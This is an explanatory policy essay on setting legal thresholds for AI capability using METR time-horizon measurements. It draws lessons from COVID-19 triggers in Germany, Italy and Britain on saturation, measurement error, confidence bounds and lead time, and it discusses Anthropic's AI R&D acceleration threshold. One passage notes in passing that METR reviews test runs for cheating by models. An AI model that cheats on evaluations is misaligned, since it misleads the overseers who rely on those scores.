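Twenty hours was therefore the upper limit of METR's low-risk finding. Above it, METR's argument no longer applies as written, but that doesn't mean danger begins there. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks. Anyone who had written 20 hours into law as a danger line would have misread the report, though the mistake would have been natural because the report offers no other number of that kind.

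The task suite behind the report could barely have measured 20 hours. METR checked its range by scoring a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent scored about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed seven tasks that seemed faulty.

### How the task suites wore out

| Date | Tasks in use | Range |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Suite 1.0, about 170 tasks | Most take people 8 hours or less |
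| January 2026 | Suite 1.1, 228 tasks | None takes longer than 30 hours |
| 8 May 2026 | Suite 1.1 | METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable |
| 20 November 2026 | New, harder tasks | Readings of up to 27 hours |

METR built suite 1.1 because few tasks remained that models could fail. Within weeks, the same thing began to happen with the new suite. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, called it "nearly saturated". A test is saturated when the best systems pass almost everything, so their scores no longer distinguish them.

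To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. For a strong model, it has few longer tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on how the model did on much shorter ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

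Saturation can even make a better result look worse. In one test, METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved the point where it predicts 50% success towards longer tasks. A law with a threshold of 10 hours would have covered the model with its original results but not with the improved ones.

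A few tasks can also decide the outcome. About 15% of suite 1.1 is public. When METR left those tasks out, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine learning tasks on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects the drop shows how much a small number of tasks can affect the estimate.

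Each change to the task suite alters the measured trend as well as the individual readings. When suite 1.1 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, METR's estimate of the pace of progress rose considerably, according to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The November tasks changed the measure again, since some are more open-ended than anything in the original suite.

### What a law written in 2025 would mean now

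Suppose that in March 2025 a legislature had placed heavy duties on any model with "a time horizon of at least 8 hours, as measured by METR". If the trend METR reported at the time had continued, the first model would have crossed the threshold in early 2027. Opus 4.6 crossed it in February 2026, about a year earlier.

The company's lawyers could have challenged the measurement on several grounds. The law does not specify a success rate, and at 80% reliability Opus 4.6 had a horizon of little more than an hour. It also does not specify a task suite, and METR introduced a new one a month before the model's result. Nor does it specify whether METR may exclude faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

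A threshold of 20 hours would have caused a different problem. From 8 May to 20 November 2026, METR described readings above 16 hours as unreliable, so neither a regulator nor a developer could have used its published measurements to show whether a model was above or below 20 hours. A trigger at that level would have begun to matter during those same months.

The law would also have given METR a job it never agreed to do. METR's measurements page lists GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as recent models without a published time horizon. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. A law would have to fund someone to measure every model it might cover, or make developers pay for the measurement.

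Even a precise reading of 8 hours might not reflect the level of capability the legislature had in mind. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it cited a trial with experienced software developers as part of its evidence that test results overstate practical usefulness. AI tools from early 2025 had made the developers' tasks take 19% longer, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). By February 2026, METR had new data suggesting that recent models made developers materially faster. Vaccination made each COVID-19 case less likely to end in hospital, so Germany had reason to raise its thresholds. Conversely, if AI systems with a given time horizon become more useful in practice, a threshold in hours should come down.

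Measuring speed-up directly would not have solved the problem of measures becoming less useful over time. METR's follow-up trial became unreliable because some developers did not want to work without AI, so they refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The measured speed-up was therefore probably too low, and this reluctance grows as the tools improve.

### Expiry dates, named versions and scheduled reviews

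A legislature can give a threshold an expiry date. Germany's federal thresholds of 100 and 165 lapsed on 30 June 2021, when the incidence was around 5, without parliament having to pass another law. Expiry forces lawmakers to reconsider a number, but it is risky for AI. If they cannot agree on a new threshold before the old one lapses, the most capable models yet could appear while no rule is in force. It would be safer if developers' obligations stayed in force after the number expired. For example, until lawmakers agreed on a new threshold, the law could require every developer above its compute threshold to treat its newest model as if it had crossed the old capability threshold.

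Besides the task suite and the success rate, a rule should name the suite's version and the method of calculation. METR's labels 1.0 and 1.1 make this possible. But a version named in law stays in force even after models saturate it, so the law also needs a procedure for moving to the next one. The simplest procedure is to test the same models on both versions and choose a new threshold that keeps the same models above and below it. If one model scores 6 hours on the old version and 7 on the new, and another scores 10 and 16, an old threshold of 8 hours should be replaced by one between 7 and 16 hours.

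Such a conversion works when the new suite changes every model's result by about the same factor. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, the horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by about 28%, so multiplying an old threshold by 1.28 would have kept both models on the same side of it. Removing the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but barely affected most other models, so no single factor would have worked. Conversions are likely to be worst for models near the limit of what the old suite can measure, where the old readings are already poor. Whoever runs the measurement therefore has to introduce the new suite while the old one can still tell the best models apart. METR's May notice came six months before the harder tasks were introduced.

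California's SB 53 already requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that contain the law's compute threshold, and the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold. Annual reviews are far apart for a number that grows about tenfold in a year, as the time horizon now does.

Forecasts can help a drafter choose the interval, but only roughly. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a best time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts much too conservative. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is close to her original figure, though it was measured on different tasks. A 24-hour threshold set that January could easily have lasted either four months or more than a year.

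Given that uncertainty, specific events should also trigger a review. One sensible trigger would be a model reaching half the threshold, which leaves one doubling in which to reconsider. Another would be the testers declaring that their suite is no longer reliable near the threshold. The rule could also require a review when new evidence changes the link between the number and the harm, as vaccination did in Germany and school testing did in New York.

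Reviews weaken the commitment that makes a fixed trigger valuable. A company that expects a review next month has a reason to lobby for a higher threshold instead of preparing to comply with the present one. Lawmakers can limit this by listing the valid grounds for a change in the rule. These would include a new task suite or better evidence about harm, but not the fact that an important model is about to cross the threshold. Lawmakers could also apply any increase only to models released after the review, so that no company could escape a duty by having the threshold raised after its model had been measured.

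## Allowing for measurement error near the threshold

On 17 January 2021 most shops in Lombardy, a region of about ten million people, had to close because the Italian government had classed it as a red zone with an Rt of 1.4. They could reopen a week later, after officials recalculated Rt for the same period from corrected data and got 0.88. Reuters' *Italy's Lombardy spars with government over virus data mishap* (2021) reported that the region and the central government blamed each other.

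### Italy's coloured zones

From November 2020, the Italian government sorted regions into yellow, orange and red zones. Yellow zones had only the national restrictions. In orange zones, restaurants and bars could offer only takeaway and delivery, and in red zones, only shops selling basic necessities could open, according to The Local's *Italy’s Covid-19 zone restrictions updated as infection rate drops* (2021).

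A region's colour depended on its risk level and on Rt. Officials worked out the risk level from 21 indicators, such as the share of intensive care beds occupied by COVID-19 patients and the time between first symptoms and diagnosis. Riccardo, Guzzetta and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure, which they helped to design, in *COVID-19 response*. Officials answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the virus was likely to spread out of control and three about whether hospitals could cope. The answers gave a risk level, which rose by one step if there were several warnings about testing or contact tracing.

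Officials used Rt both as one of the 21 indicators and to place each region in one of four scenarios. *The Traffic Light Approach* (Paroni, D'Apice and colleagues, 2021) reports that under the November 2020 rules, a high-risk region was red in scenario 4 and orange in scenario 3, while any region in scenario 1 or 2 was yellow. In January the government lowered the thresholds, making regions orange above an Rt of 1 and red above 1.25, according to Reggionline's *Covid, l’Emilia Romagna resta zona arancione*. Lombardy was at high risk and in scenario 3, so the November rules would have made it orange even with the mistaken Rt.

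### How blank fields raised Lombardy's Rt

Italy's national health institute, the Istituto Superiore di Sanità (ISS), calculated Rt from people with symptoms, using the date each person's symptoms began. Regions also filled in a "clinical status" field showing how severe the symptoms were. According to ISS's *Press Release N° 6/2021* (2021), if a record had a date but no clinical status, ISS at first assumed the person had symptoms. If the field was still blank when the region reported that the person had recovered or died, ISS reclassified the case as one without symptoms and removed it from the calculation.

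Lombardy had sent far more of these incomplete records than other regions. It then marked many of the patients as recovered without filling in the field. ISS therefore removed many older cases but still counted similar recent ones because those patients had not yet recovered. This made infections appear to be growing quickly.

Suppose a region has 1,000 new cases with symptoms in every generation, so that Rt is 1, and leaves the clinical status blank for 600 of them. All 1,000 count in the latest generation. If the region has already marked 300 of the previous generation's 600 blank cases as recovered, only 700 of that generation count, and Rt appears to be 1,000 / 700, or 1.43. As with incomplete testing, blank fields would not have distorted the estimate of Rt if ISS had counted the same share of cases in every generation.

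When Lombardy amended its records, the number of people whose symptoms had begun between 15 and 30 December fell from 14,180 to 4,918, according to emails that la Repubblica obtained and Blitz Quotidiano summarised.

The confidence interval did not reflect the problem. ISS had published it as 1.38 to 1.43, but the corrected value was 0.52 lower than the original, a difference about ten times the interval's width. Such an interval reflects random variation in the number of cases, and extra records make it narrower even if they should not have been included.

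### Who was at fault

ISS said its algorithm was correct, had not changed since April 2020 and worked the same way for every region. It sent each region its estimate in advance and treated silence as agreement, and Lombardy had never objected. ISS also said it had warned the region several times about the incomplete records. Blitz Quotidiano dates one request for a check to 7 January and reports that the region replied on 19 January.

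Lombardy's president, Attilio Fontana, insisted that the region had sent its data correctly and had never corrected it. Espansione TV's *Lombardia in zona rossa per errore, non si ferma la polemica* (2021) reported him as saying that ISS had been unable to change its procedure and had asked the region to get around the problem by putting a conventional value in an optional field. VareseNews' *Fontana* (2021) reported that Marco Trivelli, the head of the region's welfare department, said nobody outside ISS knew how it calculated Rt. ISS said it had explained the method to every region in enough detail for them to repeat the calculation.

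Lombardy and ISS largely agree about what happened. Lombardy left the field blank, and ISS's rule for blank fields turned that into a false rise in Rt. ISS is right that its software worked as designed, but the design was fragile because it counted the same incomplete record in one week and removed it in another. Lombardy was better placed to prevent the error, since it had received warnings and could have filled in the field.

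Fontana also said the region had noticed that Rt did not fit the other indicators. Its written reply to the draft order only partly supports this. In it, Regione Lombardia (2021) objected that it had 133 weekly cases per 100,000 people, while Veneto had 366 and was not red. But in the same reply, the region's own experts gave a plausible explanation for the incorrect Rt value. They called its rise consistent with the rise in cases, from 10,920 in the week ending with Christmas weekend to 13,721 in the next.

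### Why 21 indicators did not help

After the correction, Lombardy's risk level was still high. Only its scenario changed, from 3 to 1, according to the official technical note quoted in VareseNews' *Il documento dell’ISS che attribuisce alla Regione l’errore sulla zona rossa* (2021). Riccardo and colleagues defend the risk assessment by pointing out that it gave Rt very little weight. That is true of the risk level, but under the government's rule, Rt then determined whether the region was orange or red, regardless of the other 20 indicators.

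Some of the 21 indicators measured data quality. One required regions to report the date of first symptoms for at least 60% of cases with symptoms. Lombardy's incomplete records included this date but not the clinical status, so this check could not detect the problem.

A second estimate from different records would have been more useful. ISS also calculated an Rt from hospital admissions, and Fontana said it pointed to scenario 2, which meant an orange zone. If the rule had required both estimates to be above 1.25, Lombardy would not have become red. But people reach hospital later, so some regions would have become red too late.

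That disadvantage was probably modest in Italy. *Impact of tiered restrictions on human activities* (Manica, Guzzetta and colleagues, 2021) found that R averaged 0.80 to 0.93 in orange zones and 0.74 to 0.83 in red ones. The epidemic would usually still have shrunk in a region that stayed orange for an extra week, though perhaps not in one with unusually fast transmission.

Lombardy's new health councillor, Letizia Moratti, asked the minister to suspend the order for 48 hours while experts checked the figures, and later said this would have been enough. According to the region's chronology, Affaritaliani's *Cronostoria riscontro errore in algoritmo ISS* (2021), she made the request on 17 January and the region did not send its amended records until 20 January, so 48 hours would have been a little too short. A group of Lombardy's mayors suggested a different remedy, telling Bassani (2021),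 in *Dopo l’errore sulla zona rossa i sindaci chiedono alla Regione trasparenza*, that somebody would have noticed the error much earlier if the region had published its data.

South Tyrol had a similar accident with case counts. It sent Rome almost 11,000 positive tests in one day, with a note that they dated from before 15 January. Officials overlooked the note and counted the tests as new infections, which helped turn the province "dark red" on the EU's map, according to Stol's *Südtirol ist dunkelrot aufgrund einer Datenpanne*.

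### METR's correction of March 2026

METR published a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and on 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the calculation. The underlying records were sound. When METR's code fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures, it also applied a penalty that grew with the square of the curve's slope, so it favoured curves that were slightly too shallow.

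For a strong model, a shallower curve means a longer 50% horizon. Suppose tests show that a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, but they include hardly any longer tasks. The curve reaches 50% at about 10 hours with a slope of 0.6 and at about 14 hours with a slope of 0.5.

The table shows how Opus 4.6 would have fared under thresholds of 8 and 12 hours with different calculations, all of which METR tried.

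| Calculation | 50% horizon | Above 8 hours? | Above 12 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | About 14 h 30 min | Yes | Yes |
| After the correction | 11 h 59 min | Yes | No |
| One slope for all models | About 8 h 20 min | Yes | No |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | No | No |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | No | No |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min | No | No |

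The correction alone put the model one minute below a 12-hour threshold. Only the first row contains a known mistake. The other rows reflect choices that a competent statistician could defend, and using one slope for all models gave the best predictions when METR tested the methods on tasks it had held back. A company whose model was near the threshold could hire an expert to argue for whichever row suited it.

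### The largest sources of error

METR also estimated how much each source of error could matter. The figures below are for the 50% horizons of recent models.

| Source of error | Likely size |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Errors in how long tasks take people | Horizons perhaps 30% too high, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Including public tasks | 40% for Opus 4.6, usually 5% to 10% for other models |
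| The shape of the curve | Up to 35% too high |
| The mistake corrected in March | Up to 20% too high |
| Other choices, such as how to weight similar tasks | Less than 10% |

The errors in task lengths are large. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher guesses its length, and 80% of these guesses are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths in the suite are therefore likely to be overestimates. If ten tasks really take eight hours and METR records one of them as taking 20, that task joins the longest in the suite, and a model that completes it gets credit for a 20-hour task.

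Nobody can remove these errors from the data, so METR added more error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to perfectly accurate lengths. This gave an estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. METR warns against relying on that figure, because adding a similar amount of error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

METR's confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks, which it considers the most important source of error, but not for errors in task lengths or the shape of the curve. Most of the reasonable alternatives it tried still gave results inside the intervals, largely because the intervals are wide. The alternatives also tended to give lower 50% horizons and higher 80% horizons. A law would therefore probably apply to some models too early if it used a 50% threshold, and too late if it used an 80%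 threshold.

### The trend and the individual model

Reanalysing METR's data with different methods hardly changes the doubling time, but it can shift an individual model's estimated time horizon by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, a model with a true horizon of 8 hours could be measured at anywhere from about 3.5 to 18 hours.

Measurement error does much less damage to a forecast of when models will reach a threshold. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by a little over four months at 3.6 months per doubling. A 10% error in the doubling time matters even less over short periods. Rising from 3 hours to 24 takes three doublings, or about 11 months, so the forecast would be wrong by about one month.

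A legislature can therefore use the trend to decide how soon a threshold will need revision, though forecasts based on the trend become less reliable further ahead. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four statistical models fit METR's data about equally well and give similar estimates for the past but very different predictions. The trend also cannot show whether a law applies to a particular company's new model, which is what a trigger is meant to determine.

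Even large differences between individual models can be hard to establish. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* points out that the confidence intervals of GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although the newer model was obviously more capable.

That criticism is fair as a warning about single readings, but two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. Both models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of tasks raises both horizons. Thomas Kwa explains in a January 2026 note for METR that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the separate horizons. A rule could therefore name a reference model and apply to any model that does clearly better on the same tasks. Kwa adds that it still makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, so the rule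 would have to require a larger lead.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and a threshold of 8 hours

Before the March correction, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Suppose a law imposes duties at 8 hours. The point estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes and the lower bound would not trigger them, but the upper bound would. The law therefore has to specify which of the three to use.

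A rough calculation gives a 20% to 25% chance that the model's true horizon was above 8 hours, assuming the possible values form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the point estimate. The interval is lopsided, since its upper end is 4.2 times the estimate and its lower end is the estimate divided by 2.7. Basing the curve's width on the full interval gives 21%, and basing it on only the upper half gives 25%.

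The calculation also treats METR's interval as a range of probable values for the true horizon, although the interval actually measures how much the estimate would vary if METR had chosen different tasks. Centring the bell curve on the middle of the interval would raise the chance to 33%, but including the errors that the interval leaves out would probably lower it.

### Which bound to use

The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the chance that the model is above the threshold, M the harm from a missed alarm and F the harm from a false one. If the trigger does not fire, the expected harm is p × M. If it fires, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F. Firing is therefore better when:

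p > F / (F + M)

If a missed alarm does four times as much harm as a false one, the trigger should fire whenever the chance that the threshold has been crossed is above 20%. By the rough calculation, it should have fired for Opus 4.5 if a missed alarm was more than three to four times as harmful as a false one.

The same formula shows what a legislature implies about harm when it chooses a bound:

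| The trigger fires when this is above the threshold | Chance needed | Harm at which this is the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of the 95% interval | 97.5% | A false alarm is 39 times as bad |
| Point estimate | About 50% | Both errors are equally bad |
| Upper bound of the 95% interval | 2.5% | A missed alarm is 39 times as bad |

Few legislators would knowingly choose a ratio of 39 to 1 in either direction. They could instead use the top of a narrower interval, which would match a more moderate ratio.

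Italy used the lower bound for at least some decisions. ISS's *Monitoraggio Fase 2 report nazionale 39* (2021) placed seven regions in scenario 2 because even the lower limit of their Rt was above 1. The choice of bound made little difference in Italy because the intervals for Rt were narrow. Of the nine regions that Lombardy listed in its reply to the draft order, only Marche, at 0.97 with an interval of 0.87 to 1.09, had an interval that included 1. Lombardy's lower bound of 1.38 was well above the red threshold, so using the lower bound would not have protected it from a mistake in the data. The intervals for AI time horizons are much wider, and the choice of bound can matter more than the threshold itself.

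The upper bound suits duties that take little effort and are easy to reverse, such as further testing or notifying a regulator. A false alarm then uses up some staff time, while a missed alarm could leave a dangerous model unexamined. METR made a similar choice in 2025 when it used a value near the top of its forecast range to argue that OpenAI's models posed little risk. A false alarm does much more harm if it leads to an order to withdraw a model that many people depend on, so the point estimate or even the lower bound may be appropriate for such orders, unless the feared harm is catastrophic.

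An upper bound can become implausibly high when the task suite is nearly saturated. Opus 4.6's original interval ran from 6 to nearly 98 hours, according to AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*, although no task in the suite took longer than 30 hours. Under a rule based on the upper bound, the model would have crossed even a 90-hour threshold.

A worse problem with a lower-bound rule is that a company benefits when testers have too few hard tasks, because having less evidence about a model lowers the bound. Under an upper-bound rule, a company that believes its model is below the threshold has a reason to pay for more tasks and more accurate timings, since a narrower interval could put the upper bound below the threshold too.

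## Leaving enough time to act

On 13 March 2020 the scientists advising the British government realised that the country had more COVID-19 cases than they had thought. According to the minutes of their committee, SAGE, data had been reaching the modellers five to seven days late. Infections were doubling about every three days, so figures that old understated the epidemic by a factor of three to five. Even if the data had been accurate for the day they described, the government would have overestimated how much time it had left to act.

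### The parts of lead time

Lead time starts with the event that a rule should catch, such as infections passing a certain level or a developer finishing a dangerous model. Somebody then has to detect the event, estimate the number, decide what to do, and wait for the response to take effect. The table gives rough figures for each delay.

| Delay | COVID-19 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 to 10 days, from infection to a positive test or hospital admission | Up to 7 months, from the end of training to release, unless outsiders test the model earlier |
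| Estimation | 1 to 7 days | 2 to 11 weeks |
| Decision | 1 to 14 days | Days for an emergency order, a year or more for a new law |
| Effect | About 7 days | Hours to withdraw a model, months to improve security |

The COVID-19 delays add up to between 14 and 38 days. Two weeks is a common assumption for the decision. For example, the modelling study *To Procrastinate or Not to Procrastinate* allows every government two weeks after the first outbreak to decide, and counts only the time after that as delay.

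Restrictions also take time to work, partly because people already infected go on infecting their households. *Evaluating Effectiveness of Public Health Intervention Strategies for Mitigating COVID-19 Pandemic* estimates that US lockdowns had reduced Rt by 0.18 after one day, 0.49 after three and 0.76 after six, although estimates of Rt tend to make sudden changes look gradual. When a government phases restrictions in, case numbers depend more on the midpoint of the phase-in than on its first day. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (Dehning et al., 2020) simulated faster and slower phase-ins for Germany and found fairly similar case numbers whenever the midpoint was the same.

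### How low the trigger has to be

Suppose a quantity doubles every D days and a trigger fires when it reaches T. The response takes effect L days later, by which time the quantity has grown to T × 2^(L/D). If harm begins at a level H, the quantity must not have passed H by then, so the highest safe value for the trigger is:

T = H × 2^(−L/D)

If infections double every three days and the lead time is 14 days, infections rise 25-fold before restrictions work. If a region's hospitals can cope with 10,000 new infections a day, the trigger must be about 400 a day. Cutting the lead time to seven days would allow a trigger of about 2,000.

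Suppose the danger level for AI is a time horizon of 40 hours, a purely illustrative figure, and the lead time is six months. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, the trigger has to be set at 12.6 hours. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it could be set at about 22 hours. The best public models had already reached 27 hours in November 2026. At the faster rate, they would reach 40 hours about two months later.

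A drafter who overestimates the doubling time loses much of the warning. If the law used the 22-hour trigger and the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, models would reach a 40-hour horizon in three months, half the planned lead time. SAGE made the same kind of error in 2020. On 16 March it thought cases might be doubling every five to six days, and a week later it put the doubling time for intensive care patients at three to four days. Over a 14-day lead time, numbers would rise roughly sixfold at the slower rate and 16-fold at the faster one.

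A long lead time can make a trigger useless. If the response took 18 months, the trigger for a 40-hour danger level would have to be set at 1 hour 15 minutes. The best models had passed that by mid-2025, so almost every new model would set it off. A government would do better to shorten the lead time, for example by passing the law and hiring the inspectors before the trigger fires.

### A week's delay in March 2020

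The British government asked people to avoid non-essential contact on 16 March 2020 and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the response had been "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. Citing modelling, it found that a lockdown on 16 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. It also found that strong restrictions even earlier might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

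Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) reached a similar result in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*. They fitted a model to cases, deaths and travel between counties, then simulated the observed fall in transmission starting a week earlier. In the simulation, this prevented about half of the deaths recorded by 3 May.

Both effects are smaller than the formula predicts. With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay multiplies infections by five, so acting a week earlier should prevent about 80% of them. One reason for the difference is that people had already begun to stay at home, which slowed the epidemic's growth that week.

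Results are closer to the formula when models start from unrestrained growth. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes a study of China by Yang and colleagues. Their model produced 40,991 cases by the end of April if restrictions began five days earlier than they did, and 351,874 if they began five days later. This 8.6-fold difference over ten days corresponds to a doubling time of 3.2 days. For Germany, Dehning and colleagues found that a five-day difference in timing changed total cases at least threefold.

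### Six weeks' delay in the autumn

By September 2020 Britain had much better data, including a large infection survey. On 21 September SAGE recommended that the government consider several measures at once, among them a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to reduce infections. The government instead told people to work from home if they could, closed pubs at 10 pm and later introduced regional tiers. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days after the advice.

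The head of NHS England, Simon Stevens, said that English hospitals had about 2,000 COVID-19 patients at the beginning of October and just under 11,000 on 4 November, which means the number doubled about every two weeks. At that rate, an epidemic grows ninefold in 45 days. The Inquiry found that a circuit breaker in late September or early October might have made the second lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

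Late data and a wrong doubling time contributed to the delay in March. In the autumn, nearly all of the delay came from the time ministers took to decide, which is the part of lead time that a fixed trigger can remove. Ministers had an argument for waiting, since infections were concentrated in the north of England and a national lockdown would also close businesses in places with few cases. According to the earlier modelling study *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, restrictions that start everywhere on the same day can come too early in some places and too late in others. This supports using local triggers, but it doesn't explain why the worst-affected areas also waited.

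### What models of delay can prove

These studies show that when infections double every few days, a short delay leads to many more infections. Their estimates of how many deaths a government could have prevented are much less reliable, because nobody can observe the epidemic that would have followed an earlier lockdown.

Modellers have to assume how people would have behaved if governments had acted earlier. *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic* takes the decline in Rt that followed government action in the US and the UK and starts it five days earlier, with the same daily rate of decline. But people might have complied less with earlier measures. Britain had recorded 55 deaths by 16 March and 335 by 23 March, and some people who stayed at home on the later date did so because the news had frightened them.

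The study's end date also matters, because a lockdown can postpone infections until after that date. Some of the deaths avoided by 3 May may therefore have happened later. Postponement still saved lives in 2020, because doctors learned to treat the disease better and vaccines arrived in December.

Comparisons between real places show less dramatic effects. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the date of an order changed the time to reach peak cases and deaths by only about a day when treated as a continuous variable, but had a relatively strong effect among the regions that acted last. These results are some evidence against assuming that every day of delay has a large and equal effect. They don't refute the larger estimates, because the study measured how long an epidemic took to peak, and two epidemics can peak equally fast at very different sizes.

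Acting early also means acting with less information. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* concludes that in an epidemic growing as fast as COVID-19, governments effectively had no time to hold a measure back while they learned more about the disease. The argument for waiting is stronger when a measure can last only a few weeks, since a government that uses it too early may not be able to use it again at the peak.

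### Why published time horizons come late

METR first gives a new model suitable tools and adjusts them on a small set of practice tasks. The main test consists of about 1,000 runs, which could in theory take a day, but software failures and faulty tasks often force METR to restart. Reviewers then look for cheating. METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

METR's measurements can appear weeks or months after a model's release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR published the model's time horizon 15 days later. The delay was 55 days for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 77 days for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If the best time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 60% in 77 days. METR also publishes no time horizon for some models, so those models might never trigger a rule that relied on its figures.

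The delay is avoidable. METR published its result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day OpenAI released the model, because OpenAI had given METR early access. A law could require such access.

Testing before release is still too late for some dangers, because developers use models internally first. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public, so outsiders may not learn how capable an internal model is until months after staff begin using it. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release and METR takes another two and a half months to publish its time horizon, the developer's newest internal model could by then have a time horizon nearly three times as long as the published one.

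This matters most for a rule about AI-accelerated research, because the research happens inside the company. In a blog post that Fortune (2026) reported on in June, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark said Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Results from internal models make that interpretation untenable.

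### How Anthropic met its threshold by forecast

Anthropic's safety policy tries to deal with late evidence by letting the company act on a forecast. Its threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies when Anthropic can "observe or expect" its models to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that doubling means making two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in one year. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the acceleration must seem likely to continue.

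In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that the acceleration had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report expressed less confidence, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a higher value plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

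Anthropic's statements to investors changed quickly that autumn. On 26 October, it warned in a filing for its planned share sale that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

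These judgements are compatible because the first is about where the company's research is going and the second is about a single model. Zinner gives the main argument for allowing the forecast. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished, so a company that waits for the scores will make its safety decisions too late.

An early trigger is useful only if the response is ready. Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical AI development activity, carry out ambitious security research and test its models' alignment systematically. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

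### METR's assessment of 5 November

The best outside evidence on the forecast is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

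METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

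METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very uncertain about the exact share. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and forecasts for future models. Readers can see how METR analysed the benchmark scores, but they have to trust its judgement about much of the rest.

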